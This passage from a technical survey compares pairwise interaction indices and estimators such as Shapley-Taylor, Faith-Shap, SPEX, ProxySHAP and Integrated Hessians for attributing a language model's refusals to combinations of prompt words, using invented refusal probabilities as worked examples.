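Shapley-Taylor cannot tell these models apart. Faith-Shap and n-SII can, but they give each pair of words in the second model a value of zero, which is strange because any two words cause a refusal and no single word does so on its own. The zero comes from averaging two effects that cancel. With "rats" in the prompt, the double difference for "secretly" and "poison" is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With "husband" it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because "husband" already causes a refusal with either word. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same cancellation in majority votes of any size and consider it a flaw in the Shapley interaction index. Faith-Shap has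 the same flaw here, because the pairwise terms in its best-fitting surrogate are zero.

The indices can even differ in sign. In an example from *Faith-Shap*, eleven people share a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and each pair among those taking part loses 0.1 through friction. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. *Faith-Shap* treats −0.1 as the right answer and therefore favors its own index. But the first two people to arrive have a strong synergy, since neither achieves anything alone and together they produce 1.9. Both indices are accurate averages of the same double differences, but Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to that first pairing, while Faith-Shap gives more to the many larger groups, where only the friction remains.

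For three suspected words, one can score all eight prompts and calculate the three-word dividend. If it is small compared with the pairs' dividends, any of the indices will do. Otherwise, the six double differences are more informative than a pairwise summary.

It is unclear how often large three-way effects occur. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested a language-model agent with all 32 combinations of five components, such as tool use and memory, and scored its answers by their word overlap with correct ones. Three of the components had a joint dividend of +0.175, with a 95 per cent interval from +0.004 to +0.352. Liu presents this result as exploratory.

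The paper's tables give reason to expect a smaller effect. In a single run, tool use alone scored 0.284. It scored 0.217 with structured reasoning added, 0.212 with reflection added, and 0.271 with both. The double difference for the two additions is 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126. Averaged over ten runs, it is 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045. The additions are parts of an agent, not words in a prompt, so the result mainly shows how easily a higher-order effect shrinks when the experiment is repeated.

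### AND interactions, OR interactions and exact reproduction

Some researchers treat dividends as more than a summary of scores. Qin and colleagues, whose study of prompt templates came up earlier, call a dividend an AND interaction, because it adds its amount to the score only when the first word and the second word and all the others in its set are present. Qin and colleagues state a theorem, the universal matching property, according to which these interactions reproduce the model's score on every masked prompt:

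v(S) = v(none) + sum of the dividends a(L) over all non-empty subsets L of S

In the running example, "How do I kill my weeds tonight?" contains "kill" and "tonight". The subsets of these two words have dividends of 0.10, 0 and 0, which the formula adds to get the correct value, 0.10. For the full question, it gives 0.10 + 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.96.

An OR interaction adds its amount when at least one word of its set is present, so it suits redundant words better than an AND interaction does. In the earlier question about poisoning and strangling a neighbour, the refusal probability was 0.90 with either verb and 0.95 with both. With AND interactions, the description is 0.90 for each verb and −0.85 for the pair. With an OR interaction, it is 0.85 for having at least one of the verbs and 0.05 for each verb individually. One verb then gives 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90, and both give 0.85 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.95.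 Qin and colleagues prove that an OR interaction is a special kind of AND interaction. An OR fails only when all its words are masked, so exchanging "present" and "masked" turns one into the other.

The theorem does not establish that interactions are the inference patterns that make up a model's internal logic, as Qin and colleagues conclude. Three words give eight scores, and v(none) and the seven dividends are eight numbers calculated from them, so the formula would reproduce any eight numbers just as exactly, even random ones. The two descriptions of "poison" and "strangle" also reproduce the same scores exactly, though only one contains a large negative term, so the scores give no reason to prefer either as an account of what the network does.

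Dividends depend only on the scores, so two networks that reach the same scores by different computations have the same dividends. Dividends can also change with the choice of replacement word, even though the network stays the same. The dividend for "kill" and "neighbour" is 0.80 when "weeds" replaces "neighbour" and zero when "husband" does. Both are reasons not to interpret a dividend as a unit of the model's internal computation.

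A better argument rests on sparsity. Qin and colleagues sorted the interactions in multiple-choice questions by size and found that the largest 3 to 5 per cent came close to reproducing a model's score on all the masked prompts. The theorem gives no reason to expect this. No small selection of interactions would reproduce random scores, so the finding shows that the models' behaviour has structure that a fairly short list of word combinations can capture.

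Two details limit what we can conclude from the finding. Qin and colleagues allow both AND and OR interactions, so they use 2ⁿ⁺¹ numbers to describe the 2ⁿ scores for n words. Many different sets of numbers can therefore describe the scores exactly, and their extraction method aims for a sparse one, so some of the sparsity comes from the method. The list of interactions is also short only relative to the total. With 13 variable words there are 16,384 interactions, and 3 per cent of them is still about 490.

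Sparsity supports using a few interactions to predict how masking words will change the score. But to show that the network computes with "kill" and "neighbour" as a unit, an experimenter would have to find something inside the network that corresponds to the pair and change it.

### Choosing an index

Sarpong and Commey argue that when attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. For a refusal, it is easier to choose an index by the contexts it gives weight to. Every index here is a weighted average of a pair's double differences, and the weights differ widely between indices. In a ten-word prompt, a pair has eight other words around it, and the indices divide their weight as follows.

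| Index | All eight others masked | Four of the eight present | All eight present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 20.0% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Shapley interaction, n-SII | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Faith-Shap, stopping at pairs | 5.5% | 15.2% | 5.5% |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.4% | 27.3% | 0.4% |

The last column is closest to the prompt that the model refused, and no index gives it more than a ninth of the weight. Anyone who wants to know whether two words jointly caused this particular refusal should start with the double difference in the full prompt. It takes four model runs, including the one that produced the refusal. In the running example, it is 0.86.

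The dividend is suited to testing whether the pair is enough by itself, with everything else neutral. The Shapley interaction index is a reasonable choice for screening many pairs, because it gives every context size the same weight and so does not depend on the pair being effective in a nearly empty or nearly complete prompt. For a chart that divides a refusal probability of 0.96 among words and pairs, only n-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give values that add up to the right total. Shapley-Taylor is the easiest of the three to explain, because its single-word values are actual effects. Faith-Shap is the natural choice for predicting scores on other masked versions of the prompt, because its coefficients minimise the error in those predictions. The Banzhaf index makes sense when features are fragments of words.

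Most of the compute goes to running the model, and every index uses the same scores, so calculating several indices adds little. *shapiq* (2024), a software library, calculates 18 indices and related quantities exactly when there are few enough features to score every coalition.

### Reading the sign

Calling positive interactions "synergy" and negative ones "redundancy" assumes that both words in the pair raise the score. When both lower it, the signs swap. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.90, and adding "poetic", "whimsical" or both lowers this to 0.40. The interaction between the two style words is 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.90 = +0.50, which is positive even though the words are redundant. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this pattern in a model of house prices. For houses priced below the average, single features had negative effects and most of the influential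 pairs had positive interactions, which they interpret as features substituting for each other.

A negative interaction can mean two things. Between "poison" and "strangle", it means that either verb alone is enough to cause a refusal. Between "poetic" and "poisoning my neighbour", where the interaction was −0.5, it means that "poetic" weakens the refusal that "poisoning my neighbour" causes. The separate effects of the words show which meaning applies.

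Whether a positive interaction is desirable depends on the request and the score. If the score measures refusal, a positive interaction in a harmful question is what a developer would hope for, because the model is responding to the dangerous combination rather than to the individual words. In a harmless question, it identifies the combination behind an over-refusal. If the score measures harm, a positive interaction between two words that each raise harm means that together they produce more harmful text than their separate effects would predict, which is a weakness to fix. A negative interaction means either that one word alone produces most of the harm or that adding the second makes the model's response less harmful.

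## Estimating interactions in long prompts

A 40-word prompt has about 10¹² coalitions, so nobody can calculate an interaction index for it exactly. The smallest experiment that covers every pair of words takes 821 model runs: one on the full prompt, 40 with a single word masked, and 780 with a pair masked. These runs give each pair's double difference in the full prompt.

This experiment can miss strong interactions because it measures each pair in only one context, with all the other words present. Suppose a model refuses "How do I poison, strangle or drown my neighbour?" whenever "neighbour" and at least one of the verbs are present. If two verbs are masked, the third remains and the model still refuses, so every pair of verbs has a double difference of zero. Each verb paired with "neighbour" also gets zero, although no verb causes a refusal without "neighbour". Finding these interactions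 requires masking more words at a time.

### Noise in the scores

Sampling answers makes the scores noisy. With ten answers per prompt, a refusal rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, and a double difference of four such rates has a standard error of about 0.32. If no words in the prompt interacted, around 39 of the 780 pairs would show an interaction larger than 0.62 in absolute value by chance. Reducing the standard error of the double difference to 0.05 would take 400 answers per prompt, or 328,400 in all.

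The pairs also share errors. The score of the full prompt enters all 780 double differences, so if it is 0.1 too high, every estimated interaction is 0.1 too high. Sampling many more answers to the full prompt than to the others is worthwhile because it reduces this shared error.

Scoring the probability of a refusal opening avoids this noise, because rerunning a prompt gives the same number apart from tiny computational differences. This works when the experimenter can read the probabilities, the model answers without first writing out sampled reasoning, and the opening predicts actual refusals well on masked prompts. If the opening predicts refusals poorly, the scores are still repeatable but do not accurately measure refusal.

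Even with perfect scores, sampling introduces a second source of error. An interaction index averages a pair's double differences over contexts, and for a long prompt the experimenter can run only a sample of those contexts.

### Using every score for every pair

The obvious way to sample contexts is to draw some for each pair and run the four prompts that each double difference needs. With 100 contexts per pair, a 40-word prompt would take 312,000 runs. *SHAP-IQ*, which appeared earlier for its comparison of the indices' axioms, also introduced a much cheaper estimator that uses each score for every pair at once. Thies and colleagues give its formula, which for a pair of words is

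estimate = average, over the sampled coalitions S, of ± v(S) × weight(S) / P(S)

The sign is plus if S contains both words or neither, and minus if it contains exactly one, as in the double difference. The weight is the one the chosen index gives to that context, and P(S) is the probability of drawing S. Dividing by P(S) makes unlikely coalitions count for more when they are drawn, so the estimate is correct on average.

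The method requires only the scores and the sampling probabilities, and no assumptions about how the model behaves. It can estimate the interaction of any pair or larger set of words. Its weakness is high variance. Thies and colleagues prove that under the Shapley interaction index, the variance for a pair can grow in proportion to the number of words and to the square of the largest score. For sets of three, it can grow with the square of the number of words.

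If a model refuses every version of a 40-word prompt, every score is 1 and every interaction is zero. A sampled estimate of an interaction can still differ from zero, because its plus and minus terms cancel only on average. If the experimenter first picks a coalition size at random and then a random coalition of that size, the standard error is about 10/√m for m coalitions, or 0.11 for 8,210 coalitions.

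Subtracting a constant from every score reduces this error without changing any interaction. If the experimenter takes one answer from each of the 8,210 coalitions, scores it 1 for refusal and 0 otherwise, and subtracts 0.5, the standard error is at most 0.055. The 821-prompt experiment with ten answers per prompt uses the same number of answers, but its standard error can be as high as 0.32. The two estimates measure different quantities, since the first averages over contexts and the second uses only the full prompt. Still, spreading the answers over more prompts is better for screening.

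### Regression with interaction terms

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) fits the regression behind *Faith-Shap* to a sample of masked prompts. This regression adds interaction coefficients to KernelSHAP. If it includes a coefficient for every pair of words, the coefficients estimate the Faith-Shap values.

PolySHAP is meant to improve estimates of single-word Shapley values, so it uses the pair coefficients only as an intermediate step. It gets the single-word values by dividing each interaction coefficient equally among its words, which undoes the correction that earlier reduced the value for "kill" from 0.52 to 0.09. Someone studying interactions can stop before this division and keep the pair coefficients.

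The regression needs more scores than coefficients. A 40-word prompt has 820 coefficients for words and pairs, and 10,700 with all sets of three words included. With too few scores, many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore let the experimenter include only some interactions. The Shapley values still converge to the right answer as the sample grows, but a pair left out of the regression gets no value. Leaving out interactions therefore doesn't help find pairs that the experimenter didn't already suspect.

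Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 prediction problems, most of them using tabular data or images. The one language problem used 14-word excerpts from film reviews and DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify sentiment. Adding interactions generally made the Shapley values more accurate. In problems with 60 or more features, only a few sets of three features fit within the budget, and the improvement was modest. They measured errors only in the Shapley values, so their results don't show how accurate the pair coefficients are.

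One of their theorems shows that a regression that ignores pairs can still give good single-word values. If the sample contains the complement of every coalition (the prompt with exactly the other words masked), ordinary KernelSHAP and the regression with all pairs give identical Shapley values. This follows from the difference v(S) − v(complement of S). A pair's effect is added to this difference when S contains both words, subtracted when S contains neither, and absent when S contains only one. Giving each word a separate effect of half the size would change the difference in the same way. Pairing coalitions therefore corrects the single-word values for pairwise effects, but estimating the interactions themselves still requires the regression with all pairs.

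### Searching for a few large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing all the pairs by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They rewrite the score as

v(S) = sum, over all sets of words T, of (−1)^(number of words of T present in S) × F(T)

This is a form of the Fourier transform. Each set of words T has one coefficient, F(T). The formula adds F(T) when an even number of the words in T are present and subtracts it when an odd number are. For "How do I kill my neighbour?", the coefficients are 0.25 for the empty set, −0.25 for "kill", −0.20 for "neighbour" and 0.20 for the pair. With both words present, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90. A pair's coefficient is always a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction, which is 0.80 here.

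Dividends could describe the same scores, but they amplify noise. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for large dividends, failed in practice for this reason. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the scores, so small errors in the scores stay small.

To find the large coefficients, SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small sets, usually of fewer than five words.

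1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masked prompts. A transform of the 256 scores produces 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many sets. If large coefficients are rare, many totals contain just one.
2. Run the 256 prompts again with a fixed selection of words switched, so that present words disappear and masked words return. A total changes sign if its dominant set contains an odd number of the switched words. Repeating this with other selections produces a pattern of sign changes that identifies the set.
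3. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other totals, which can expose further large ones, and continue until no more appear.

The selections in the second step come from an error-correcting code, the kind that protects digital messages from interference, so SPEX can recover a set even when noise has reversed some of the signs. For 1,000 features it needs 55 selections, whereas switching one feature at a time would take 1,000. Kang and colleagues use three independent sets of base masks, so the total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. A 40-word prompt takes 27,648 runs, or 6,912 or 1,728 with fewer base masks.

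SPEX outputs a surrogate made of the coefficients it found, which an experimenter can convert into any of the usual indices. If the behaviour isn't sparse, several large coefficients fall into the same totals and SPEX can fail to separate them. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the runs can go in parallel, but early results can't be used to choose later masks.

### Testing the surrogate on held-out masks

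Faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts the model's scores on altered prompts. Kang and colleagues measured it on 10,000 random masks per input that were separate from the fitting sample:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the scores from their mean)

Perfect predictions give 1. Always predicting the mean score gives 0, and worse predictions give negative values.

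The SPEX experiments used film reviews with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP questions require simple reasoning over a paragraph, such as counting or adding, and the features were words. HotpotQA questions require information from several encyclopaedia articles, and the features were sentences. The score was the classifier's output for "positive" on the film reviews, and the probability of reproducing the original answer, on a log scale, on the question-answering datasets. The table compares SPEX with the best single-feature method and with a regression on all pairs.

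| Task | Features | Single features | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | too many | 0.55 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too many | 0.71 |

Interactions clearly matter in these tasks. But for a prompt of about 40 words, most of the gain comes from including pairs at all, and an ordinary regression does nearly as well as SPEX or slightly better. SPEX is most useful when there are too many pairs to list, though even then an R² of 0.55 leaves 45 per cent of the variation unexplained.

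In the removal test, each method selects the features to mask to change the model's output most. With 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as the pairwise methods on film reviews and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it beat the single-feature methods.

For the recovery test, Kang and colleagues used the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering each HotpotQA question. They calculated what share of the sentences in each method's ten strongest interactions were marked. SPEX had the highest share at every sample size they tried. In an example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but the annotations record what a person needs to answer the question, and a model may reach the same answer in a different way.

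The SPEX experiment closest to a refusal gave GPT-4o mini a trick question. A runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model must answer true or false to the claim that one should not pull the lever. It wrongly chose "False" 92.1 per cent of the time. The score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", much like a refusal score based on the first token. SPEX found a strong negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same question, SPEX gave negative values to many words in a closing remark about not having stretched. Deleting the remark raised accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent. This deletion is better evidence than the attribution because it tests the result on a normal prompt.

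### Fitting boosted trees to the masked prompts

Tens of thousands of runs are feasible for a small classifier but take a lot of compute for a large chat model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by adding a second assumption, called hierarchy. If a set of words has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller sets inside it should usually have large ones too.

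To check this, they ran SPEX on 20 sentiment inputs and 20 image captioning inputs until its R² passed 0.9. They then took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each set. More than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients. They did not run this check on question answering.

ProxySPEX first masks words at random and scores the resulting prompts, then fits gradient boosted trees to the scores. A decision tree predicts the score through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "kill" is present and then whether "neighbour" is. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. An interaction can enter the prediction only if its words occur together on a path through some tree.

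ProxySPEX then uses a formula to compute the exact Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, without running the model again. It keeps the largest coefficients and can re-estimate them by regression on the original scores. About 200 coefficients were enough in the sentiment and captioning tests. Like SPEX, it returns a surrogate that can be converted into any index.

On those two tasks, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only roughly three times faster for sentiment and five times faster for captioning, because fitting the trees also takes time. Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX on four tasks with the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero and here used only single features. ProxySPEX was about 20 per cent more faithful, and removing the features it chose changed the output more. At the same budget, SPEX beat the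 lasso in the removal test only on sentiment, because it needs so many runs. The main text and the appendix name different Llama models for the question-answering tests, so it is unclear which model produced those results.

These tests used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n runs, which would be about 430 to 1,700 for a prompt of 40 words. This range is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

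Tree models predict poorly when hierarchy fails, meaning that a set of features has a joint effect but the smaller sets inside it have none. Butler and colleagues built an artificial score with this property from ten random sets of five features, and the trees predicted it less accurately. The training algorithm chooses a tree's first split by how much that split alone improves the prediction. If a word matters only in combination with others and its effects cancel out on average, splitting on it brings no immediate improvement, so the algorithm won't favor it.

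Thies and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees. If the trees differ from the model, the interactions do too. Their own estimator, ProxySHAP (2026), also starts with boosted trees but splits the answer into two parts:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

This holds because the indices are linear. ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and can estimate the second with the sampling formula from *SHAP-IQ*. The variance then depends on the size of the errors instead of the scores. This works like subtracting 0.5 from every score, but with a much better guess than 0.5.

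The exact part is the sum of contributions from each root-to-leaf path in the trees. Suppose a tree predicts 0 when "kill" is absent, 0.10 when only "kill" is present, and 0.90 when "neighbour" is present as well. The first path does not test for "neighbour", so it contributes nothing to the pair's interaction. The second contributes −0.10 because it requires one of the words to be absent, and the third contributes +0.90. The interaction is 0.80, as before. This method takes much less computation than extracting Fourier coefficients, especially for deep trees.

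The correction can make the estimates less accurate, because estimating the interactions of the errors adds noise, and for large sets of features that noise can exceed the bias the correction removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. In medium-sized problems it helped only with budgets above 10,000 runs, so for a 40-word prompt an experimenter would usually leave it out and accept the trees' bias.

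Thies and colleagues compared estimators on 54 datasets by the error in the interactions themselves, which is a more direct test than predicting scores. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for Shapley interactions, often by orders of magnitude. However, this test requires knowing the true interactions. For most kinds of model that means scoring every coalition, which they did only for up to 25 features. Their language dataset again used 14-word film-review excerpts, which have only 16,384 coalitions each, few enough to score them all. In many of the tabular datasets, the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees, which favours an estimator built on trees, but ProxySHAP's advantage persisted for other kinds of model.

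### Whether refusals are sparse and hierarchical

These four papers test their methods on sentiment, question answering, images and tabular data, but not on refusals. The savings they report apply to refusals only if refusals have the same structure.

Zhang and colleagues found that swapping an inert word hardly changed refusal rates, which suggests that an attribution can leave out many of the words in a prompt. This is some reason to expect sparsity, but a refusal may work like a threshold, and thresholds produce many interactions. If a model refuses whenever at least three of five alarming words are present, the score has 16 non-zero Fourier coefficients besides the constant. If it refuses whenever at least five of nine are present, the score has 256. By comparison, SPEX found an average of about 150 for film reviews of 32 to 63 words. Using log-odds as the score could reduce the number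 of coefficients, because words whose effects add up before the model's last step would then need only one each.

Hierarchy seems likely for the most familiar kind of refusal, in which several words are dangerous together. The coefficients for "kill" and "neighbour" are about as large as the one for the pair, so they would be easy to find with a tree. The interaction in "How do I prevent his infection?" would be harder to find if the substitutes were "promote" for "prevent" and "recovery" for "infection". Of the four possible versions, only promoting an infection and preventing a recovery are harmful. If a model refuses only those two, each word has an average effect of zero, although the interaction is −2. Using opposites as substitutes makes this pattern more likely, which is another reason to choose neutral ones.

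A bigger problem is that random masking rarely produces a prompt close to the one the model refused. SPEX and ProxySPEX mask about half the words. If a refusal depends on five words at once, only one random mask in 32 keeps them all, and if it depends on ten, one in 1,024 does. For a 40-word prompt, only about one mask in 900 keeps 30 or more words. A surrogate can therefore score well on 10,000 random test masks while being badly wrong about nearly complete prompts, because only about eleven of the masks keep that many words. Fumagalli and colleagues and Thies and colleagues instead sample every coalition size equally often, so roughly a quarter of their masks would keep 30 words or more. This works better for refusals, and the held-out masks should be sampled the same way, with R² reported separately for nearly complete prompts.

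For a 40-word prompt, it is probably best to start by merging the words into about ten phrases and scoring every coalition of phrases. If the words have to stay separate, a regression on all pairs with several thousand masks is simpler than SPEX and, in the tests above, was about as faithful when both methods used many runs. With only 1,728 runs, SPEX often did better than the pairwise regressions. The experimenter should measure the strongest pairs from any of these methods again in the full prompt with new answers, because picking the largest of 780 noisy estimates favours pairs whose errors happened to be large.

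## What changes when inputs are discrete tokens

Masking either keeps a word or removes it. Gradient methods instead measure how the score changes as a word's internal representation moves gradually away from a baseline. This suits inputs such as temperatures or drug doses, where intermediate values are also possible inputs. Prompts have no intermediate values, because a user cannot type anything halfway between "weeds" and "neighbour".

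### Integrated Gradients

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. The gradient of the score measures how quickly the score changes as each of these numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the prompt itself can be misleading. If a model refuses with probability 0.999, small changes barely affect the score, so the gradient is close to zero even for the words that caused the refusal.

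Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this problem by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the value of input number i as

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where f is the model's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the prompt. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. A word's value is the total for all the numbers in its embedding, and the words' values add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, completeness, corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values.

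In "How do I kill my neighbour?", let the baseline be the embeddings of "draw" and "weeds". Let k and n measure how far "kill" and "neighbour" have moved from their replacements, from 0 to 1. The simplest function that matches the four invented refusal probabilities is f = 0.1k + 0.8kn. Both words move together along the line, so k = n = α and

φ("kill") = ∫₀¹ (0.1 + 0.8α) dα = 0.50

φ("neighbour") = ∫₀¹ 0.8α dα = 0.40

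These are the same as the Shapley values for this question.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a score that varies smoothly with the embeddings. The probability that the response opens with a refusal and the projection onto a refusal direction both vary smoothly, but a judge's label on a sampled answer does not.

### Integrated Hessians

A word's Integrated Gradients value is itself a function of the input. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply the method a second time, to find how much of one input's value comes from another. They call the result Integrated Hessians. For two different inputs i and j,

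Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

The second derivative measures how the effect of one input changes as the other changes, so it is a continuous version of the double difference. The "main effect" of an input, Γᵢᵢ, is what remains of its Integrated Gradients value after subtracting its interactions. All the main effects and interactions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

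In the running example, the second derivative is 0.8 everywhere and the average of αβ is ¼, so the interaction between "kill" and "neighbour" is 0.20. The total includes it twice, once in each order, so the pair gets 0.40, half of the double difference of 0.80. The other half goes into the main effects, which are 0.30 for "kill" and 0.20 for "neighbour", although "neighbour" has no effect by itself. Values from Integrated Hessians are therefore not directly comparable with the interaction indices described earlier.

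The evidence on text consists of examples. Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT rated it positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and Integrated Hessians showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network rated the sentence negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, such as those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". These interactions plausibly explain why only DistilBERT handled the negation correctly, but Janizek and colleagues also report that many interactions in other sentences made less intuitive sense.

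Their numerical tests used simulated data with continuous features. One test compared the interactions for individual inputs with the true ones. The rank correlation was 0.99 when the features multiplied each other, but only 0.31 when the true function took the minimum or maximum of two features, though 0.31 was still the best result of any method they compared. The low correlation is a little discouraging for refusals, because minimum and maximum are the same as AND and OR when features are either present or absent.

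Networks that use the common ReLU activation function pose a further problem. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so these networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead takes second derivatives of the network's average output when random noise is added to the input. In a language model, that noise would move every embedding away from its token.

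Gradients don't necessarily save computation either. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, a prompt of 40 single-token words has 163,840 inputs, so a matrix covering every pair of inputs has about 27 billion entries. *SmoothHess* warns that matrices of this size are computationally demanding. If only word-level totals are needed, an experimenter can differentiate along the direction in which each word moves, which takes 40 calculations for each point on the path. With 256 points, the number of samples that Janizek and colleagues used for text, this takes 10,240 calculations, each requiring more computation than an ordinary run of the model. By comparison, masking every pair of words once takes 821 runs.

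### Points on the path that match no token

Halfway along the line in the running example, one embedding is the average of "kill" and "draw", and the other is the average of "neighbour" and "weeds". No prompt produces these embeddings, so they never occurred in training and the model's response to them cannot affect any user. The attribution still depends on that response.

Suppose a second model has the score f = 0.1k + 0.8kn³. It responds strongly only when the second embedding is close to "neighbour", but it gives the same scores as the first model when k and n are each 0 or 1.

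| | First model, 0.1k + 0.8kn | Second model, 0.1k + 0.8kn³ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal on the four real prompts | 0.00, 0.10, 0.00, 0.90 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.00, 0.90 |
| Double difference | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, "kill" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, "neighbour" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Hessians, each order | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Integrated Gradients ranks "kill" first in one model and "neighbour" first in the other, although a user could not tell the models apart with any of these prompts. The difference might interest someone studying the network's internal workings, but it is an artefact when the goal is to find which words cause a refusal.

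Sarpong and Commey list the path among the choices that an attribution study should report. Such choices help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Where the path starts

For text, Janizek and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, which they describe as the usual encoding of the padding token. The path from this baseline scales each word's embedding up from zero rather than blending it with another word's. The intermediate embeddings still match no token, and neither does the zero vector if the model's padding token has a nonzero embedding.

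The padding token's embedding is at least in the vocabulary. But because software normally hides padding from the model, training may have done little to teach the model to treat a visible padding token as an absence of information.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends using the mask token when the model has one. DistilBERT and similar models learn by filling gaps in sentences, which the mask token marks, so they have learned to treat it as a missing word. This is a good reason to use it with those models, but chat models usually learn by predicting the next token and have no mask token trained in this way.

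The baseline also determines the total that the words' values add up to. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.30 when the embeddings of "kill" and "neighbour" are both zero, because the request is then unintelligible. The total is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, compared with 0.90 when the baseline is "draw" and "weeds". Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over many baselines from the training data when there is no natural choice, but each path from baseline to input still passes through embeddings that match no token.

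### Paths through real words

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose intermediate points are words. It reports better results than Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods on several language models and datasets. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another way to choose a curved path with points close to real words.

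These paths have two drawbacks. First, an accurate integral requires closely spaced points, but the vocabulary has a limited number of words between "weeds" and "neighbour", so some steps may be large and the values may not add up to f(x) − f(x′). Second, *Sequential Integrated Gradients* points out that replacing several words at once can change the meaning of the sentence. A path from "draw my weeds" to "kill my neighbour" could pass through a request that the model refuses for some other reason.

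The sequential method therefore moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, which keeps the intermediate inputs closer to the original. But if only "kill" moves, completeness requires the total attribution for its embedding to equal the score of the full prompt minus the score with "kill" replaced, or 0.90 − 0.00 = 0.90. For "neighbour", the total is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Apart from any rescaling, masking one word at a time gives the same values, so the sequential method also counts the joint effect twice.

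Sinha Roy and Kundu tested their method on sentiment classification and question answering, where it mostly beat existing methods on three measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted answer's probability after removing the highest-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. Log odds is the change in that probability on a logarithmic scale after masking the top words. All three test a gradient method by masking words. They are reasonable tests of how a method ranks single words, but they don't test interactions. And if masked prompts are the standard of accuracy, an experimenter with enough compute to run them might as well calculate the attribution from them directly.

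### Words made of several tokens

Masking avoids these paths, but splitting words into tokens causes other problems. If a tokenizer splits "neighbour" into "neigh" and "bour", masking either piece makes the word unrecognisable. The 0.80 previously attributed to "kill" and "neighbour" then appears only when "kill", "neigh" and "bour" are all present.

| | Words as features | Tokens as features |
|---|---|---|
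| Shapley value of "kill" | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shapley value of "neighbour" | 0.40 | 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction of "kill" with "neighbour" | 0.80 | 0.40 with each piece |
| Shapley interaction of "neigh" with "bour" | none | 0.40 |

The interaction between the two pieces is as strong as the interaction of either piece with "kill", but it shows only that a word is incomplete without both pieces. In a long prompt with many split words, such interactions could fill much of a list of the strongest pairs.

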